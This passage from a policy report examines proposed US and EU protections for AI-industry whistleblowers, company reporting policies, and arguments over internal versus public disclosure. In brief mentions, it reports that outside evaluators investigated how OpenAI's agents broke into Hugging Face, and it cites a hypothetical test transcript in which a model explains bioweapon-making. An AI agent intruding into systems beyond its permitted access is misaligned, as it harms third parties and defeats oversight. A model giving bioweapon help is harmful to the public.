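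However, the proposed wording may be too broad. It would extend protection to organizations as well as individuals, and could include a corporate customer trying out an unreleased product. Companies have no general duty to admit outside testers, and some might admit fewer if withdrawing access could lead to a lawsuit. Sayidali and colleagues accept that a tester who breaks the terms of service can fairly lose access. A definition limited to people whom a company engages to evaluate safety would cover the researcher in this example and be less likely to discourage companies from granting access.

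#### Equity and silencing agreements

Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to mention equity, because equity makes up so much of AI workers' pay. They cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. At that pay, double back pay for a year out of work would be about $1.1 million if a court counted equity and $480,000 to $620,000 if it counted only cash. Courts have disagreed about whether workers can recover unvested equity. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence that names the clawback of equity as a form of retaliation.

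Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI is their main example, but the equity proposals would probably not have helped him. The bill forbids retaliation only for protected acts, such as reporting to the government or a manager, but he put his equity at risk by refusing to sign an agreement.

Gitau and colleagues want the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to include a ban similar to the SEC's Rule 21F-17. Under that rule, the SEC can penalize a company for an agreement that would discourage reports to the agency, even if the agreement never stopped anyone. One such case in fiscal year 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty. As introduced, the AI bill would make an agreement unenforceable against a protected report, but a worker who doesn't know that might still be discouraged from reporting.

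Under such a ban, OpenAI's exit agreement would have been unlawful as soon as the company presented it, assuming the agreement made no exception for protected reports. But OpenAI could have complied by adding an exception for reports to the government and to managers. It could still have demanded that departing staff never criticize it in public, so Kokotajlo would have faced much the same choice.

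#### Penalties and other changes

The most aggressive proposals concern penalties. Gitau and colleagues would let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which is $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime punishable by up to one year in prison, or up to five if the worker had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Since such dangers are the main reason for the bill, the higher maximum could apply in a large share of cases. These penalties would deter retaliation but also give companies a much stronger reason to fight the bill.

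Smaller changes would protect people who refuse to break the law or who help a colleague make a report. Another would treat punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise, as California law already does. Workers on visas can lose the right to stay in the United States along with their jobs, so Gitau and colleagues also propose letting them get temporary permission to stay and work while a complaint is pending. This addresses a weakness in the bill, because double back pay two years later is of limited use to someone who has had to leave the country.

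### Cash awards

The bill offers no reward to people who report. The National Whistleblower Center, which usually advocates rewards, explains that Congress tends to create them when it passes broad standards for an industry, and that it has not passed such standards for AI. This pattern makes practical sense because rewards like the SEC's are a share of the money collected from offenders. When a company does something dangerous but legal, there is normally no fine to share.

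Gitau and colleagues suggest a different incentive, which is to give whistleblowers their unvested equity early if they suffer retaliation. This would not depend on the government collecting a fine, but it would help only people who could prove retaliation.

### The defense bill and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed protections nearly identical to the bill's as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill. Congress passes a version of that bill almost every year, and Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also wrote that the amendment would extend protection to contractors, but the original bill already covers independent contractors.

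The same month, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. It combines whistleblower protections with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. GAP, the Center and Psst had rejected that kind of trade six months earlier.

The whistleblower section in the draft of U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) copies the remedies and most of the procedures from the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but it changes what workers can report. It drops security vulnerabilities as a category and defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law. It also protects any disclosure or conduct covered by two paragraphs of the whistleblower law for federal employees. Those paragraphs cover reports of substantial and specific dangers, regardless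 of how the employer responded, and refusals to break the law.

If courts applied those paragraphs to AI workers, the draft would already contain some of the changes that AIWI and CARMA want. But Congress wrote those paragraphs for government staff, and a company could argue that they don't fit private employment. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, doesn't help workers on this point because it mentions only reports about violations of federal AI law.

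The ban on state laws is narrower than the December 2025 signatories had feared. It would spare general laws, such as California's Section 1102.5, and workers' rights under judge-made law. It would probably override much of SB 53, but the draft would replace some of that law with federal duties. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and the whistleblower section would protect employees who reported a developer's failure to do either. The federal duties and the ban would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

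Developers that broke the new rules could be fined up to $1 million a day, and Congress could use that money to pay whistleblower awards. By the Center's reasoning, a law like this is the natural place for such awards, but the draft's whistleblower section does not include any.

A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups had all opposed it by mid-June. The sponsors had not formally introduced it when DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) appeared that month.

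As of early December 2026, none of the three proposals is known to have become law. *The Future of AI Regulation*, Smulison's article for the Center, describes the Senate and House versions of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as still pending. If neither passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, both will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

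## The call to publish company policies and the debate over reporting channels

GAP, the National Whistleblower Center and Psst have also backed Publish Your Policies, a campaign for AI companies to publish the rules for their internal whistleblowing channels. AIWI launched it on July 30, 2025, at the National Whistleblower Day event in Washington. The launch post, *Call on AI Companies*, lists 24 organizations and 11 individuals as signatories. Besides these three groups, they include Transparency International, The Signals Network, the Future of Life Institute, Daniel Kokotajlo, Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Whistleblower Aid is not on the list.

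The campaign page, AIWI's *AI Companies*, sets out two levels of openness. At Level 1, a company publishes its full policy, including who can report, what they can report, who investigates, and whether employees could enforce the policy's promises in court. At Level 2, it publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, the number of retaliation complaints, and the share of whistleblowers who have since left. AIWI checked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, and Mistral. All six disclosed that they had a policy, but only OpenAI had published its policy, and none had reached Level 2.

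AIWI argues that companies lose almost nothing by publishing their whistleblowing policies, because the policies contain procedures and not trade secrets. Companies such as Heineken and the chip equipment maker ASML already publish theirs, and a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% publish statistics on whistleblowing cases. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Karl Koch would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

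AIWI's ratings measure only openness, and a company can publish a bad policy. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* gave Google 4.9, OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7, when only OpenAI had published its policy. OpenAI scored 3 for the range of people its policy protected, while Google and Anthropic each scored 10. These scores give little support to AIWI's suggestion that companies with unpublished policies are unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI's.

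### What the companies have published since

Anthropic became the second of the six to publish a policy, in December 2025, but it released only part of its rules. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the document covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own safety rules for increasingly capable models. Other misconduct falls under policies Anthropic had not published. Staff can report anonymously to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if the report concerns that officer. Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews of its compliance with the policy, which AIWI calls a first among frontier companies. Anthropic would reach Level 2 only if it published results.

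OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one on January 12, 2026. AIWI had sent the company an evaluation of the old version, which Psst's Jennifer Gibson helped review. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new version at least partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy when the evaluation arrived. SB 53, which requires large developers to have anonymous internal channels, had taken effect less than two weeks before the new policy replaced the old one. The law may explain the timing of both companies' publications better than the campaign does. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still had not published their policies in late January.

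OpenAI's new policy sets out a more formal process for misconduct reports than for safety concerns. OpenAI (2026) says it aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, investigate it and give an update within 30 days. If someone raises an "AI Safety Concern", the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can take the matter to a committee of the board, but OpenAI sets no deadline and says this process is not a formal investigation. AIWI praises the new timelines without mentioning that they are given only for misconduct reports.

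An intentional violation of OpenAI's safety policies counts as misconduct, so the response to a report largely depends on how the compliance team classifies it. An engineer's report that managers deliberately hid a test result in breach of company policy should lead to an investigation, while a report that managers saw the result and wrongly judged the model safe may lead only to a review.

AIWI also objects that the policy does not make its ban on retaliation legally binding beyond what statutes already require. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not forbid. Someone fired for reporting a lawful but dangerous practice might therefore have no grounds to sue under the policy.

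The policy also says staff are always free to report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. It lists regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not journalists or independent testing organizations, and it treats unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

That omission became more important in the fall of 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Koch and two co-authors report that Korbak had been a point of contact for outside evaluators investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni says he heard that the company had lost trust in him for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". All three say they stayed within the mandates of their jobs. The public evidence is not enough to tell who is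 right. Even if they had gone to the evaluators as whistleblowers, the clause on outside authorities would probably not have covered them.

### Whether insiders should use internal channels

AIWI works on internal channels mainly because people will use them anyway. Its *INSIDE AI #16* cites the SEC's 2021 report to Congress, according to which about 75% of that year's award recipients had first raised their concerns inside the company. All of them later went to the SEC, so the figure shows that whistleblowers try internal channels, but not that they work. It also leaves out people whose employers fixed the problem and people who gave up.

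Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, followed whistleblowers from their first report to their last. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by GAP and Wikipedia. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers first reported internally and half externally, but at least 83% made their last report externally. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (a range because some records were unclear). At least 40% had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on what they reported.

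The sample is small. It consists of people who became well known, which probably explains why only 13% sought anonymity. Government bodies accounted for 43% of the cases, and intelligence was the most common field, so the even split in first reports is a poor guide to what staff at an AI lab would do. The shift from internal to external reports is more reliable, since Beri and Baker cite a separate study that found the same pattern.

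AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders also provide direct evidence that AI workers distrust their employers' channels. A large share of those interviewed did not know or understand how their company's system worked, and one expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using it. It is hard to say how common this distrust is, because AIWI gives quotations but no percentages, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblower group.

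Distrust may be justified. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. If the 75% and 95% figures described the same population, internal reporters would suffer retaliation about six times as often as people who go straight to the SEC. The figures describe different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different, but it is plausible that internal reporters face more retaliation, because a company cannot easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

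The National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers, who must act in the company's interest. Workers who report only internally can also lose legal protection. The Supreme Court has held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

The Center's advice is compatible with its support for the campaign, because a published policy lets employees see who would read their report before they decide whether to make one, without alerting anyone. One insider told AIWI that it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another said that managers would automatically learn who had taken the training on the procedures. Publication helps such employees even if the policy convinces them to take their concerns elsewhere.

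Better internal channels could still prevent harm, because a company can stop a launch faster than a regulator can. AIWI cites a 2020 study from George Washington University that analyzed nearly two million internal reports at over 1,000 public companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This may be partly because well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer laws. It seems reasonable to push companies to improve their channels while advising anyone with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before reporting internally.

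### A government office for AI reports

A worker who decides to go to the government must still find an agency that will understand the report. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) recommended that California consider a secure hotline or office for AI disclosures, with procedures for receiving, sharing and acting on them. Both work at LawAI but were giving their own views. They argued that with these procedures, companies would worry less about leaked trade secrets and whistleblowers would have more reason to think the risk was worth taking. They expected that without them, no one would be clearly responsible for the information and officials might ignore it.

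California now has part of this. OpenAI's policy directs staff to the state attorney general's hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues or breaches of SB 53, and New York's attorney general has the portal mentioned earlier. Besides a place to send reports, Bullock and Arnold wanted officials who could respond quickly and competently. That would require technical staff for a report about a flawed model evaluation.

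Beri and Baker also favor a dedicated office that would accept anonymous tips, pay rewards and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. They warn against copying the staffing of the SEC, which received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and made awards to 47 people. Critics say the 30 to 50 employees who sort the tips are far too few. An AI office would surely get fewer tips, but each might take an expert days to assess.

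The idea's main weakness is that an office can enforce only existing laws. If a company took a lawful risk, the office could warn other agencies or Congress but might have no power to stop a release. Such a warning would still be an improvement, since officials cannot consider new rules for a danger they have not heard about.

The European Union went further in November 2025, when its AI Office, which oversees the most capable general-purpose models, launched an online tool through which whistleblowers can report concerns securely. AIWI calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialized in AI, but AIWI is not a neutral judge, because Koch helped develop the tool. CARMA's Abra Ganz, who also advised the project, is one of Gitau's co-authors.

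The tool has an advantage over an American hotline because European law regulates more of what AI companies do. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, lists model evaluation and risk management among the subjects that the California and EU rules cover. A lab that ignores a serious danger may therefore be breaking EU law even if it violates no American statute. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders who report breaches of EU law, as well as people who help them.

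An engineer in San Francisco could presumably tell the AI Office about a model sold in Europe, but might get little protection. A European rule against retaliation would be hard to enforce if the engineer were fired in California, and the company might argue that the engineer had disclosed trade secrets to a foreign government. Anyone considering this would benefit from talking to lawyers in both places first.

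### Protection for going public

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not say when, if ever, a worker could go to the press and keep legal protection. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure in three situations:

- The worker has already reported the problem, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time.
- The worker reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.
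- The worker reasonably believes that other channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

They argue that this would be lighter than new regulation, because companies could keep innovating while insiders could alert the public if something went wrong. They also call direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in American law, which overlooks federal employees. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from overnight flights. In 2015, in a case that GAP counts among Tom Devine's victories, the Supreme Court held that agency rules against releasing the information did not deprive MacLean of the law's protection.

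Company executives fear that such a right would let staff release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, replies that whistleblowers usually go to the media only after official channels have failed. The 30 cases fit that description fairly well. But most of these people had little protection if they went public, and some might have gone to the press sooner if the law had made it safer.

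The condition about retaliation is probably too loose. Retaliation is so common that almost any AI worker could reasonably fear it and skip the other channels. Under the European rule, as summarized in OpenAI's policy, the test is whether a report to a *public authority* would expose the worker to retaliation or the evidence to destruction. A worker who distrusts only the employer would still have to try the government first, unless the danger was imminent. An American law could use the same wording.

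The wording proposed by Gitau and colleagues leaves a bigger gap around dangerous technical details. It excludes classified information, but most of a company's secrets are not classified, so a worker might claim protection for publishing model weights or the transcript of a test in which a model explained how to make a biological weapon. A safer rule would protect the warning but not the release of hazardous material. The worker could tell a reporter that the model had failed the test and that the company released it anyway, but could give the transcript only to the government.

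The same approach could work for trade secrets, with whistleblowers protected only for disclosing what the public needs to understand the danger. But a company can more easily deny an allegation when the evidence is secret. A government office that could confirm it had received and checked the evidence would help, which is another argument for creating one.

### Professional standards

In remarks from 2024 that AIWI reprints, GAP's Dana Gold considered a fix from Congress unlikely and said that the tech industry could instead adopt "professional ethics standards like engineers, lawyers and doctors have". She also wanted companies to treat employees as an early warning of problems.

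A professional code could require people to speak up, whereas a whistleblower law protects those who choose to. An engineer told to leave a test result out of a safety report could answer that the profession forbids it, and colleagues and managers would have the same duty. The code would cover lawful but dangerous conduct and would still apply when people changed employers. Bullock and Arnold warned California that if the law protected reports only when a company had broken its own policies, companies would have a reason to write weak ones. A professional code would avoid this problem because no single company could lower a shared standard.

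A code might even help in court. Many states forbid firings that violate public policy, and New Jersey's Supreme Court said in 1980 that a professional code of ethics can sometimes express such a policy. But the doctor who brought that case lost, so a code could add to a statute's protection but would be a poor replacement for it.

Gold's three examples also differ in their priorities. Engineering codes typically put public safety first, while lawyers have strong duties to keep their clients' secrets. An AI code would have to specify what happens when safety and confidentiality conflict, which is what whistleblowers most need to know.

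Enforcing the code would be even harder. Doctors and lawyers can lose their licenses, but nobody needs a license to train an AI model. If AI companies enforced the code themselves, it would resemble the White House accord that OpenAI signed in September 2026, whose commitments President Trump called "morally binding". Koch and co-authors criticize that accord for leaving companies to police themselves. An independent professional society could not stop a company from firing an employee, but it could investigate the dispute and say publicly whether the employee had done what the profession requires.
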